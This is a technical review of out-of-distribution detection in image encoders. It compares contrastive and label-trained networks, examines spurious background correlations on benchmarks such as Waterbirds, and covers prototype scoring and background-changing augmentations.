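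The citation therefore supports a claim about detecting adversarial examples, and the CADet paper also cites it for that purpose in its review of earlier research. The sentence about backgrounds probably cites the wrong paper. Ryali and colleagues did train encoders with altered backgrounds, so the idea doesn't depend on this citation, but the work by Ma and colleagues is not evidence that such training improves detection.

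### Do labels teach finer distinctions?

A contrastive encoder might do worse on plants because it never learned to notice small differences between similar things. Cole, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?*, trained SimCLR on a million photographs from each of several collections. They then trained a simple classifier on each encoder and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained with labels throughout:

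| Photographs | SimCLR | Label-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and animal species | 49.3 | 79.1 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet | 64.4 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Scenes | 50.1 | 53.9 | 3.8 |

The gap was three times as large for species as for ImageNet, and BYOL was still about 25 points behind on species. Cole and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss may produce coarse features that can distinguish a dog from a car but not two similar species.

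Yang and colleagues illustrate what such an encoder may miss. Their SimCLR encoder performed near chance at detecting unfamiliar facial expressions. When they mapped which parts of a face most affected the encoder's representation, the eyebrows and mouth had little influence. This is one selected example, but it is consistent with the low score.

These results make it plausible that missing fine detail hurts detection, but they don't show that it explains the plant result. A detector only needs to tell plants from ImageNet's classes, not one plant species from another. Also, the species labels in Cole and colleagues' comparison taught their label-trained network exactly the distinctions it was tested on, but none of the 110 plant classes in the detection test is an ImageNet class.

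The same table also fits the background conjecture. SimCLR came closest to the label-trained network on scenes, where the surroundings are the subject of the image. An encoder that captured scenes well and small objects badly would produce this pattern.

The two explanations may overlap. Several ImageNet animals live among the same leaves, so leaves don't help much to tell them apart. Training with labels could teach a network both to use finer features of the animals and to give less weight to the leaves.

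### What the two test sets contain

ImageNet-O puts label-trained networks at a disadvantage by design, because it includes only images that fooled a label-trained ResNet-50. The label-trained encoder in the CADet comparison is also a ResNet-50, so it may well make similar mistakes.

Later results support this. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested eight networks with 21 detection scores each and reported the best score for every test set. Among eleven widely used sets, ImageNet-O was the second hardest for a ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 69.2%. For EVA02-L, a larger and more accurate network, it was the seventh hardest, at 18.0%. The images are apparently hard for a ResNet-50 in particular.

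The way ImageNet-O's images were selected helps explain why the label-trained encoder did so badly on them, but it doesn't apply to the plant photographs, which weren't selected that way. ImageNet-O is also somewhat difficult for the contrastive encoder, since the confidence of a classifier trained on top of it was barely better than guessing, at 54.1%.

Some of the supposedly OOD images also contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, count an image as OOD only if no ImageNet object appears anywhere in it, even in the background. They inspected 400 random images from each test set, left out the unclear ones, and found an ImageNet object in 2.5% of the plant photographs and 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images. Sometimes the classes overlapped, as with pickles in ImageNet-O and cucumbers in ImageNet, and sometimes a familiar object happened to be in the picture.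 A detector that recognises such an object and accepts the image is marked wrong.

This can't explain the plant result. AUROC is an average over the OOD images, so 2.5% of them can contribute at most 2.5 points. Even if those images had added nothing to the contrastive encoder's AUROC and the full 2.5 points to the label-trained encoder's, removing them would still leave a gap of more than 9 points.

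Contamination of 20.2% is enough to affect the ImageNet-O results. If both encoders scored the contaminated images like ordinary ImageNet photographs, removing them would raise the contrastive AUROC from 82.3% to about 90% and the label-trained one from 70.7% to about 76%, widening the contrastive encoder's lead. The lead would shrink if the label-trained encoder had recognised the familiar objects much more confidently than the contrastive one, which is also possible. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that removing contaminated images made little difference to a modern network, EVA02-L, whose AUROC rose by 1.0 point on ImageNet-O and stayed at 99.8% on the plants. No published version of the CADet comparison uses the cleaned images.

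### Plant detection in 2025 and 2026

Newer encoders trained without labels can detect the plants almost perfectly. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them and a label-trained network of similar size, using ImageNet as the familiar data. All four are vision transformers, a newer architecture than ResNet-50. The ranges below cover the label-free scores the paper tested: a nearest-neighbour distance, Residual, and an estimate of how probable a representation is.

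| Encoder | Training images | AUROC on plants | AUROC on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, no labels | ImageNet | 41.4–48.0 | 66.4–69.6 |
| DINO, no labels | ImageNet | 86.7–92.7 | 79.8–82.0 |
| DINOv2, no labels | 142 million images | 99.1–99.3 | 83.2–86.7 |
| Label-trained | ImageNet-21K | 94.7–99.1 | 88.2–91.4 |

An encoder trained only on ImageNet, without labels, can still do fairly well on plants. DINO was trained this way and reached 92.7% with Residual, compared with 78.6% for the contrastive ResNet-50. DINO trains on different crops of the same photograph, which usually share a background, but it uses no negatives. Its architecture also differs from that of CADet's encoder, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped.

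MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches of a picture, scored below 50%, rating the plants as more familiar than ImageNet's own photographs. It isn't trained to match two views, so a model can fail on plants without the contrastive shortcut.

DINOv2's result fits poorly with a simple version of the background conjecture. DINOv2 had a larger BG-Gap than standard ImageNet networks on ImageNet-9, but it still separated the plants from ImageNet with an AUROC above 99%. Relying on backgrounds in classification evidently doesn't prevent an encoder from detecting plants. However, DINOv2 was trained on far more images than CADet's encoder, which may have included many plants.

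The CADet paper called the plant test set challenging because earlier work considered its classes close to ImageNet's, but by late 2026 it was the easiest of the common tests. In Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests, it had the lowest FPR95 of all 15 test sets for all eight networks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 each had an AUROC of 99.6% on the plants with a simple classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. Even a label-trained ResNet-50 reached 93.8% with its best detection score.

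For contrastive encoders trained on photographs and captions, success in rejecting the plants depended on how the detector scored the images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight of these encoders, including versions of CLIP. When the detector used only how well an image matched the names of ImageNet's classes, FPR95 on the plants averaged 41.8%. When it also compared each image with 5,000 other words, chosen to be far in meaning from the class names, FPR95 fell to 1.2%. The encoders were the same in both cases, so their representations already held the information needed to reject the plants, but the first scoring method did not use it.

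Success on the plants doesn't carry over to harder images. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test set from 655 photographs in ImageNet's validation set that turned out to show none of the 1,000 classes. One is a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. Because these photographs come from ImageNet itself, a detector can't rely on differences in how people gathered the images. DINOv3 had the lowest FPR95 of the eight networks, but it was still 64.4%. More than half of the photographs show close relatives of a familiar class, so a detector has to make fine distinctions as well as deal with shared surroundings.

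### An experiment that would test the conjecture

A direct test would change the backgrounds of the plant photographs and leave both of CADet's encoders unchanged. Researchers could choose plants with a clear outline, such as a single flower, cut them out, and paste them onto different scenes. They would need to cut out the ImageNet objects too and paste them onto backgrounds from the same class, so that the detector couldn't separate the two groups by their rough edges. A third encoder could sort the scenes by whether they are common or rare in ImageNet.

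The quantity to watch is how far the contrastive encoder falls behind the label-trained one, since an unfamiliar background may make detection easier for both. The two main explanations predict different results:

| Test images | If shared backgrounds are the cause | If missing fine detail is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Plant on a scene common in ImageNet | The gap stays or widens | The gap stays |
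| Same plant on a scene rare in ImageNet | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| New, distinctive object on a plant photograph's background | The gap remains | The gap mostly disappears |

The last row also addresses the fern problem. If the contrastive encoder has as much trouble with a garden tool pasted onto foliage as it does with a plant, the foliage is the cause. If it has trouble only with plants, it may be treating the plants themselves as familiar background.

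The AUROC gap between the two encoders could shrink simply because the label-trained encoder starts at 95.3% and can gain less than 5 points, while the contrastive one can gain more than 16. The experiment should therefore also measure how much each new background changes the out-similarity, in standard deviations of that encoder's ImageNet values.

Retraining the encoder with altered backgrounds, as Guille-Escuret and colleagues proposed, would test whether their remedy works. It would test less clearly whether background reliance caused the detector's difficulty with plant photographs, because new augmentations can also change what the encoder learns about objects.

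## What happens to detection when the background is controlled?

No published study seems to have run the plant experiment described above, but two studies control the background more simply. They fix how often each class appears with its usual background in the training images, then test the detector on images that have one of those backgrounds but no object from the training classes. Nearly all of their encoders learned from labels, so most of the results apply only indirectly to contrastive encoders.

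### Waterbirds at three correlations

Ming and colleagues made three versions of Waterbirds that differ in the correlation $r$, the share of each bird type that appears on its matching background (waterbirds on water, landbirds on land). At $r=0.5$ the background gives no information about the type of bird, and at $r=0.9$ it predicts the type correctly nine times out of ten. For each version, they *fine-tuned* a pretrained ResNet-18 by continuing its training with the bird labels.

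The spurious OOD images were land and water scenes from Places, the collection that also supplied the backgrounds for Waterbirds. The non-spurious ones were SVHN's house numbers and two other collections of scenes, LSUN and iSUN. The detector used the *energy score*:

$$S(x) = \log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the network's output for class $k$ before conversion to a probability, so the score is high when at least one output is high. The table gives averages over four runs, in percent:

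| Correlation | FPR95, spurious | FPR95, non-spurious | AUROC, spurious | AUROC, non-spurious | Birds classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.89 | 19.20 | 88.5 | 92.8 | 96.9 |
| 0.7 | 74.22 | 37.35 | 81.0 | 92.5 | 96.6 |
| 0.9 | 74.39 | 51.32 | 79.8 | 86.8 | 94.7 |

FPR95 for spurious OOD images rose from 59.89% to 74.39%, with nearly all of the increase between 0.5 and 0.7. The standard deviations across runs were 12 to 13 points, so the size of this increase is uncertain. Classification accuracy fell by only about 2 points, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed the problem.

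Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation makes detection much worse and that spurious OOD images are harder to detect than non-spurious ones. Both conclusions fit the table, but the correlation doesn't explain why spurious images are harder to detect. The gap between the two kinds of image was largest at $r=0.5$, at 41 points, and shrank to 23 points at $r=0.9$. At $r=0.5$ the background didn't help the network tell the birds apart, yet the detector still accepted three times as many land and water scenes as other OOD images. Those scenes may be hard to reject because they resemble the background that fills most of a training image.

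The correlation raised FPR95 more for the non-spurious images, by 32 points, possibly because a network that relies on backgrounds gives low scores to birds in unusual places. The threshold must then fall to accept 95% of the birds, which lets in more OOD images of every kind.

Ming and colleagues also found that the network classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence that the network uses the background when there is no bird, but weaker evidence about detection, because the network assigns a class to every image, including those the detector rejects.

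### Coloured digits and hair

Ming and colleagues ran a second test that isolates the correlation better but uses artificial images. They trained a network from scratch to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s on red, green, purple or pink backgrounds. Each digit had two usual colours, and $r$ was the share of its images on each of them. With four colours, $r=0.25$ means no correlation, and $r=0.45$ means 90% of images have a usual colour.

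The spurious OOD images were other digits on the same colours, so they showed a new object against a familiar background. As the correlation $r$ rose from 0.25 to 0.45, FPR95 increased from 5.40% to 30.45% for these images and from 0.17% to 7.65% for non-spurious ones. The increase in percentage points was larger for the spurious images, as we would expect if the network had learned to rely on the colour.

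A third test used CelebA, the celebrity portraits mentioned earlier. The network learned to recognise grey hair from training images in which 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. The spurious OOD images showed bald men, and the network classified 86.5% of them as grey-haired. FPR95 was 71.28% for bald men and averaged 13.94% for the non-spurious sets. Gender can't account for all of this difference, because the pictures of bald men also show faces, as the training images do, while non-spurious images such as house numbers don't. Lowering the correlation between gender and grey hair from about 0.8 to 0.7 reduced FPR95 for bald men by only 1.1 points.

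### Better scores help less with spurious images

Ming and colleagues compared the energy score, which uses only the network's outputs, with four other scores on Waterbirds at $r=0.7$. These included ODIN, a method from Liang, Li and Srikant, and the Gram score, which checks whether features inside the network vary together as they did in training.

| Score | Computed from | FPR95, spurious | FPR95, non-spurious |
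|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Outputs | 74.68 | 47.53 |
| ODIN | Outputs | 77.25 | 34.06 |
| Energy | Outputs | 74.22 | 37.35 |
| Mahalanobis | Internal features | 69.35 | 0.80 |
| Gram | Internal features | 58.25 | 0.65 |

Mahalanobis distance accepted only 0.80% of the non-spurious images but 69.35% of the spurious ones, so this detector would look almost perfect on the usual test sets. The result fits the earlier analysis of distances, since land and water backgrounds are typical of the training data.

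Changing the training objective helped little. Ming and colleagues tried five methods meant to make a classifier ignore features that vary between environments. The best method, for which Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds, focuses training on the combination of bird and background with the highest loss. It lowered FPR95 from 74.22% to 70.79%, a drop much smaller than the variation between runs. This is consistent with Ming and colleagues' theorem that a classifier can still rely on the background after such training.

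### SPROD: several prototypes for each class

Zohrabi and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and changed only the score. Their method, SPROD, represents each class by one or more *prototypes*, which are averages of training representations. It builds them in three stages:

1. It scales the representation of each training image to length 1, then averages the representations within each class. This gives one prototype per class, which lies close to the images with the usual background.
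2. It assigns every training image to the nearest prototype, and some images end up in the wrong class. It then splits each class according to where its images ended up and averages each part separately. The assumption is that a waterbird that ends up among the landbirds has something in common with them, such as a forest background.
3. It moves each training image to the nearest of its own class's new prototypes, then recomputes the averages. This corrects the groups if, for example, some waterbirds on land stayed with the main group in stage 2.

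The detection score is the distance to the nearest prototype of any class, and a smaller distance means a more familiar image. SPROD needs class labels for the training images, but not background labels, OOD images or tuning.

A simplified example shows what the splitting does. Suppose that an encoder has two entries, +1 or −1 for the type of bird and +2 or −2 for water or land, so that the background counts for more than the bird. If 95% of the birds are on their usual background, the first prototypes are (1, 1.8) for waterbirds and (−1, −1.8) for landbirds. A waterbird on land is then closer to the landbird prototype, so stage 2 gives such birds a prototype of their own. Leaving out the scaling to length 1, the distances to the nearest prototype are:

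| Test image | Entries | One prototype per class | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1, 2) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | (1, −2) | 2.01 | 0 |
| Boat on water | (0, 2) | 1.02 | 1 |

Before the split, the boat is closer to a prototype than the waterbird on land is. Afterwards, a threshold can accept both birds and reject the boat. The boat's distance hardly changes, so the improvement comes from recognising the familiar bird in an unusual place. This still requires the encoder to represent boats and birds somewhat differently.

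### The five datasets

Zohrabi and colleagues tested SPROD and 11 other scores on five datasets:

| Dataset | Familiar classes | Spurious features | Spurious OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds and landbirds | Water or land | Scenes without birds |
| CelebA | Blond and other hair | Gender | Bald men |
| UrbanCars | Urban and country cars | Background and a second object | The background and second object without a car |
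| Animals MetaCoCo | 24 animals | Eight kinds of setting | Two other animals |
| Spurious ImageNet | 100 ImageNet classes | Various, such as bird feeders | The feature without the object |

The correlation was 90% for Waterbirds and CelebA and 95% for UrbanCars. Zohrabi and colleagues assembled Animals MetaCoCo themselves from an existing collection of animal photographs. The main comparison used a frozen ResNet-50, meaning one with no fine-tuning on these datasets, which had learned from ImageNet's labels. The table shows AUROC in percent for SPROD and four of the other scores:

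| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 61.9 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 61.3 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 72.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 85.0 |

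SPROD had the highest AUROC on every dataset, but its lead was often tiny. It beat nearest neighbours by 0.2 points on Waterbirds, and the runner-up came within 0.2 points of it on the animals and on Spurious ImageNet. The runner-up was a different score on each of those last two datasets, and both scores did badly elsewhere, so SPROD's main advantage is its consistency. Its average FPR95 was 49.1%, compared with 58.4% for nearest neighbours.

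No score worked well on CelebA, where SPROD still accepted 93.7% of the bald men. The confidence and energy scores did worse than guessing on both CelebA and UrbanCars.

It is less clear how much the way of splitting the classes matters. Zohrabi and colleagues also tried a version that finds the groups with *k-means*, a standard clustering method that does not use classification mistakes. Its average AUROC was 84.2%, only 0.8 points below SPROD's. SPROD was better on the three datasets with the strongest correlations, by 4.3 points on CelebA but by less than a point on Waterbirds and UrbanCars.

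### Why the two studies disagree on Waterbirds

In the first study, even the best score accepted more than half of the birdless scenes. In the second, SPROD accepted only 4.7% of them, and nearest neighbours 4.8%. Zohrabi and colleagues also tested a frozen ResNet-18, which helps to separate the possible causes. The table gives AUROC in percent for birdless scenes:

| | Ming and colleagues | Zohrabi and colleagues | Zohrabi and colleagues |
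|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | ResNet-18, fine-tuned | ResNet-18, frozen | ResNet-50, frozen |
| Correlation | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 68.1 | 62.3 |
| Energy | 81.0 | 69.4 | 62.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 74.4 | 90.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | Not tested | 93.9 | 98.6 |
| SPROD | Not tested | 98.3 | 98.8 |

The choice of score makes the largest difference. With the same frozen ResNet-18, AUROC rises from 68.1% for confidence to 98.3% for SPROD. Ming and colleagues tested neither of the two scores that did best. Mahalanobis is the only distance score that both studies used, and its FPR95 was almost the same on the two ResNet-18 networks, at 69.35% for the fine-tuned one and 69.1% for the frozen one.

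In another experiment, Zohrabi and colleagues changed only the last step of SPROD's scoring, converting the distances into class probabilities and using the highest probability as the score. Detection became much worse, especially on the datasets with two classes. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the distances, so an image at distances of 10 and 15 from the two prototypes gets the same probabilities as one at distances of 1 and 6, although the first is much further from both classes.

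Encoder size matters for some scores. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC on Waterbirds rose from 74.4% for ResNet-18 to 90.2% for ResNet-50 and 96.1% for ResNet-101. With SPROD, it rose only from 98.3% to 99.0%.

Both studies began with pretrained networks, but Ming and colleagues then fine-tuned theirs on the birds. Zohrabi and colleagues tested the effect of fine-tuning directly, using ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 at correlations of 50% and 90%. Fine-tuning generally made spurious OOD detection worse, most of all for scores based on internal features.

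They don't establish why. A likely reason is that an encoder trained to separate two kinds of bird can discard features that distinguish birds from everything else, much as the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks failed to separate dogs from cats. If the background predicts the label, fine-tuning may also make the encoder emphasise it. A frozen ImageNet encoder keeps the features it learned for a thousand classes, including many that are irrelevant to telling the two kinds of bird apart.

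Output-based scores may be an exception. At $r=0.9$, the energy score had an AUROC of 79.8% with Ming and colleagues' fine-tuned ResNet-18, but only 69.4% with Zohrabi and colleagues' frozen ResNet-18. The studies differ in other details, so this comparison can't show that fine-tuning helped, but it suggests that fine-tuning alone doesn't explain Ming and colleagues' poor results.

### Is an empty scene a fair stand-in for a new object?

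At least one of Ming and colleagues' spurious test images shows a boat, but most of the scenes in the Waterbirds test have no prominent object. Such a scene could be harder or easier to reject than a boat on the same water.

An empty scene could be harder to detect than one with a new object because it contains nothing unfamiliar. If the familiar classes are birds, an encoder with good features for boats can use them to reject a photograph of a boat, but it can reject an empty lake only by the absence of a bird. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) offers some support for using backgrounds as a substitute for new objects. It shows that features from background regions of familiar photographs resemble those of real OOD images, and that both lie far from the familiar classes. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, and the background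 features come from parts of ordinary benchmark photographs, not whole empty scenes.

The empty scenes could also be easier to reject because every familiar image in Waterbirds is a collage. The cut-out birds may leave visible edges, while the scenes from Places are unaltered, so a detector could reject the scenes partly because nothing has been pasted into them. Neither study controls for this. UrbanCars is also made of collages, and its scenes with a second pasted object were harder to reject than its plain backgrounds. Zohrabi and colleagues expected this because the second object is another spurious feature, but the marks left by pasting could also contribute.

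Animals MetaCoCo avoids both problems. It contains 31,625 photographs of 26 kinds of animal in settings such as grass, snow, rock and water. In each test round, two kinds are OOD and the other 24 are in-distribution. The OOD images therefore show new animals in familiar settings, and none of them is a collage.

SPROD did much worse here than on Waterbirds, with an AUROC of 82.1% instead of 98.8% and an FPR95 of 70.1% instead of 4.7%. Nearest neighbours had led the classifier's confidence by 36 points on Waterbirds, but the two scores tied at 79.7% on the animals. How well a score rejects empty scenes is evidently a poor predictor of how well it rejects new animals in familiar places.

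However, the lower results don't measure the effect of the background. If wolves are OOD while dogs and foxes are familiar, the animals are hard to tell apart. The number of classes also differs, and confidence tends to do better with many classes. The link between animal and setting is also fairly weak. About 77% of the dolphins are in water, but the cats appear in all eight settings, and only a quarter are on grass, their most common one. A better test would show the same new animal against both familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds.

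### Encoders trained without labels

Zohrabi and colleagues repeated their comparison with ten encoders. Nine had learned from labels, and the tenth was a small version of DINOv2, which learned without them. This is the most direct evidence so far on how an encoder trained without labels handles spurious OOD images. The closest match among the other nine is ViT-S, a label-trained vision transformer of similar size. AUROC in percent was:

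| Dataset | Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 | Nearest neighbours, label-trained | SPROD, DINOv2 | SPROD, label-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 99.3 | 94.0 | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| CelebA | 43.4 | 53.2 | 63.4 | 60.9 |
| UrbanCars | 83.9 | 91.2 | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| Animals MetaCoCo | 91.2 | 83.3 | 91.2 | 85.0 |
| Spurious ImageNet | 80.5 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| Average | 79.7 | 80.3 | 87.2 | 85.1 |

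The nearest-neighbour columns matter most here because that score, like DINOv2, uses no labels. With nearest-neighbour scoring, DINOv2 accepted 1.6% of the birdless scenes in the Waterbirds test at the 95% threshold, while the label-trained encoder accepted 39.7%. DINOv2 was also clearly better on the animals but worse on CelebA and UrbanCars, and the two encoders' averages are almost equal.

Training without labels therefore doesn't always make an encoder worse at rejecting spurious OOD images. The comparison is weaker evidence about contrastive learning, because DINOv2 doesn't use a contrastive loss. Its very large training set could also explain its good results.

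CLIP, which does use a contrastive loss, also did well on Waterbirds. With a frozen CLIP encoder, SPROD had an AUROC of 99.0% and an FPR95 of 2.9%. But CLIP learned from captions, which may well mention the bird and not the water. A model trained only to match two crops of the same photograph has no captions to indicate which part matters.

Small differences between papers' results deserve little weight. Zohrabi and colleagues collected published Waterbirds results for a method that scores an image by using CLIP to compare it with the class names. Three papers report AUROCs of 98.4%, 93.3% and 90.3% for this method, and its FPR95 ranges from 5.9% to 25.7%.

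Results on ordinary OOD images don't settle how controlling the background affects detection either. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) compares Mahalanobis scores across self-supervised and other pretrained encoders, using ImageNet as the familiar data, but doesn't control the backgrounds. It tests a variant, *relative* Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts an image's distance to the training data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class. This variant consistently did better than the ordinary distance on NINCO, a set of images checked to contain no ImageNet objects.

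Zohrabi and colleagues found the reverse on Waterbirds, where the relative distance had an AUROC of 65.2% with DINOv2 and the ordinary distance had 99.1%. With only two classes, a scene that is far from both is probably also far from the training data as a whole, so the subtraction may remove most of the evidence that the scene is unfamiliar.

A test of spurious OOD detection with an encoder like SimCLR or MoCo is still missing. Recent studies that use contrastive training or encoders on Waterbirds measure classification instead. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) applies the InfoNCE loss to versions of a photograph with regenerated backgrounds, but its main results are average and worst-group accuracy. *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports results for Waterbirds classifiers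 trained on one randomly chosen photograph per class. They scored 67.4% with MoCo-v3 (a later version of MoCo), 57.1% with DINOv2 and 71.9% with CLIP, with standard deviations of about 6 to 9 points.

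## How do background-changing augmentations work, and what do they improve?

Standard augmentations usually leave the same scene in both views of a photograph. A *background-changing augmentation* keeps the object but removes, replaces or swaps the background during training, so the encoder can no longer match the two views by background. Ryali and colleagues developed three versions, BG_RM, BG_Random and BG_Swaps, and tested them most fully on MoCo-v2.

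### Finding the object without labels

All three versions need a *mask*, a map that marks each pixel as object or background. The best tools for making masks learn from outlines drawn by people, so using them would defeat the purpose of training without labels. Even supposedly unsupervised methods often start from a network trained on human labels. When Ryali and colleagues started one of these methods from an untrained network instead, its masks were worse than the rough ones it had learned from.

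They got around this in three steps:

1. They trained a network on ImageNet with BYOL, which uses no labels.
2. Several hand-written rules for spotting the most conspicuous part of a picture gave them rough masks for 2,500 photographs. The network learned to predict these masks, and its predictions, which were cleaner, became the targets for the next round.
3. They trained a final mask-maker, DeepUSPS², on the cleaned masks from all the rules together, and ran it over the training photographs once, before the contrastive training began.

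DeepUSPS² beat the version that relied on human labels on two of three test sets and scored about a point lower on the third. It marks whatever stands out, so a mask can cover several objects.

### Grey, random and matching backgrounds

BG_RM replaces the background of a view with a flat shade of grey, chosen at random each time. BG_Random replaces it with the background of another photograph in the batch, after removing that photograph's object and filling the gap with the surrounding scenery. One view might then show a mallard on a street and the other the same mallard in a forest.

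BG_Swaps does the same to the two views and also adds a negative whose background matches the first view. If $q$ is the first view, $m_q$ its mask (1 on the object and 0 elsewhere) and $r$ a random photograph, the extra negative is

$$m_q\, r + (1-m_q)\, q$$

This negative is the first view with the mallard's outline filled by part of another picture. It keeps the street from the first view, while the positive has a different scene, so an encoder that matches images by background would match the first view to the negative.

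In the earlier example of a background-only encoder, with 1,000 negatives and a temperature of 0.1, the loss was 0.12 with ordinary views. When the two views have unrelated backgrounds, the positive is no more similar to the first view than any negative is, and the loss rises to $\log 1001 \approx 6.9$, the same as for guessing. If one negative also shares the first view's background, with a similarity of 0.9, the loss rises to $\log(1 + 8103 + 999) \approx 9.1$, worse than guessing.

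The program makes these changes only some of the time. In BG_Swaps, each view has a 20% chance of getting a new background, so the two backgrounds differ in about 36% of pairs. The matching negative also appears 20% of the time. The other augmentations stay in place.

### What changed for MoCo-v2

After 220 epochs, BG_RM had raised MoCo-v2's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.7% to 69.1%, and BG_Swaps had raised it to 69.5%. The effect on ImageNet-9, the test with exchanged backgrounds, was much larger. The table gives accuracy in percent and the BG-Gap in percentage points:

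| Test | MoCo-v2 | With BG_RM | With BG_Swaps | Label-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.6 |
| Object on black | 74.4 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| Background only, object covered | 14.8 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| Mixed-Same | 81.8 | 84.0 | 87.9 | 86.2 |
| Mixed-Rand | 70.7 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 78.9 |
| Mixed-Next (misleading) | 67.0 | 73.0 | 82.2 | 77.2 |
| BG-Gap | 11.1 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 7.3 |

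BG_Swaps cut the BG-Gap by about two thirds, to roughly half the label-trained network's gap. Accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds rose from 67.0% to 82.2%, five percentage points above the label-trained network.

Part of the improvement may come from training on composite images, since BG_Swaps fills in backgrounds the same way ImageNet-9 does. But that training should help equally on Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, and accuracy rose by 6.1 points on Mixed-Same and 13.4 on Mixed-Rand. Accuracy also rose from 14.4% to 18.2% on ObjectNet, whose photographs are not composites.

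The improvement persisted after 800 epochs, when the BG-Gap was 4.4 points with BG_Swaps and 10.0 without it. BYOL uses no negatives, but BG_Random alone reduced its gap from 9.1 to 4.4 points after 1,000 epochs, so an encoder can lose much of its background reliance without matched negatives. SwAV improved least, from 10.9 to 9.3 points with BG_Random after 100 epochs, possibly because Ryali and colleagues changed the backgrounds only in its two large views and not in its six small crops.

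In another test, BG_Swaps raised accuracy from 52.0% to 56.0% when the simple classifier on top of the encoder learned from only 1% of ImageNet's labels, compared with a gain of 1.2 points when the classifier had all the labels. This may be because a classifier with few labels is less able to discount background features. If so, a detection score that uses no labels might benefit even more.

BG_Swaps can reduce accuracy when the model has to classify the background itself. On Places-205, where the task is to name the scene, it lowered MoCo-v2's accuracy from 28.7% to 25.8%.

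### Which parts of the method matter

To find out where the gain comes from, Ryali and colleagues changed the backgrounds in one part of the training task at a time. They used more accurate masks here, from a tool called U²-Net that learned from 10,553 hand-drawn outlines:

| Which backgrounds change | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| First view, to grey | 67.8 |
| Both views, to grey | 69.3 |
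| First view, to a random background | 68.3 |
| Second view, to a random background | 68.2 |
| Both views, to random backgrounds | 69.1 |
| Both views, plus a matching negative | 69.7 |

Grey backgrounds had almost no effect when only the first view of each photograph had them. MoCo-v2 later uses the second view as a negative, so greying both views also adds grey backgrounds to the negatives. When each view has a 20% chance of getting a grey background, about 13,000 of the 65,536 negatives in the queue have one. The encoder then has to use the object to distinguish a grey first view from these negatives. BG_RM therefore seems to work largely by accidentally supplying negatives with matching backgrounds, which gave Ryali and colleagues the idea of supplying them deliberately.

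One matching negative is enough, since using five changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Matching the negative to the first view or the second made no difference. But changing backgrounds too often lowers accuracy. When each view had a 50% chance of a random background, accuracy was 66.8%, lower than with no background changes.

Random cropping mattered far more for accuracy than any of these changes. With a fixed central crop, MoCo-v2 reached only 26.8%, and adding BG_Swaps raised this to 49.6%. Ryali and colleagues suggest that random cropping may itself teach an encoder to rely less on the background.

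### How accurate the masks need to be

Better masks hardly improved ImageNet accuracy. With U²-Net's masks, BG_Swaps reached 69.7% instead of 69.5%, and after 800 epochs the difference had vanished. Ryali and colleagues then damaged the U²-Net masks on purpose. The table shows how many points of ImageNet accuracy each method still gained over plain MoCo-v2:

| Mask | Gain with BG_RM | Gain with BG_Swaps |
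|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Flipped left to right half of the time | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Rotated by up to 25° | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Shifted by up to a quarter of the object's size | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Replaced by a rectangle around the object | 0.1 | 1.0 |

BG_Swaps kept half of its gain even when the masks were plain rectangles. But these tests measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, where the background usually helps, so they don't show whether an encoder trained with poor masks still relies less on backgrounds.

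### Why two other kinds of training gained nothing

Ryali and colleagues also changed backgrounds while training a ResNet-50 with labels. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.4% without background changes and at most 76.6% with them, at any strength they tried. Training for 300 epochs instead of 90 made no difference. They then tried RotNet, which learns without labels by predicting how far an image has been rotated. Background changes never raised its accuracy above the 36.1% it reached without them.

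RotNet trains on one image at a time, while MoCo-v2, BYOL and SwAV train by comparing views. Ryali and colleagues therefore speculate that changing the background helps when training depends on comparing images, because the background can otherwise serve as a shortcut for judging whether two images are similar or different. The changes also broke the link between object and background for RotNet but did not help it, so breaking that link was not enough in itself.

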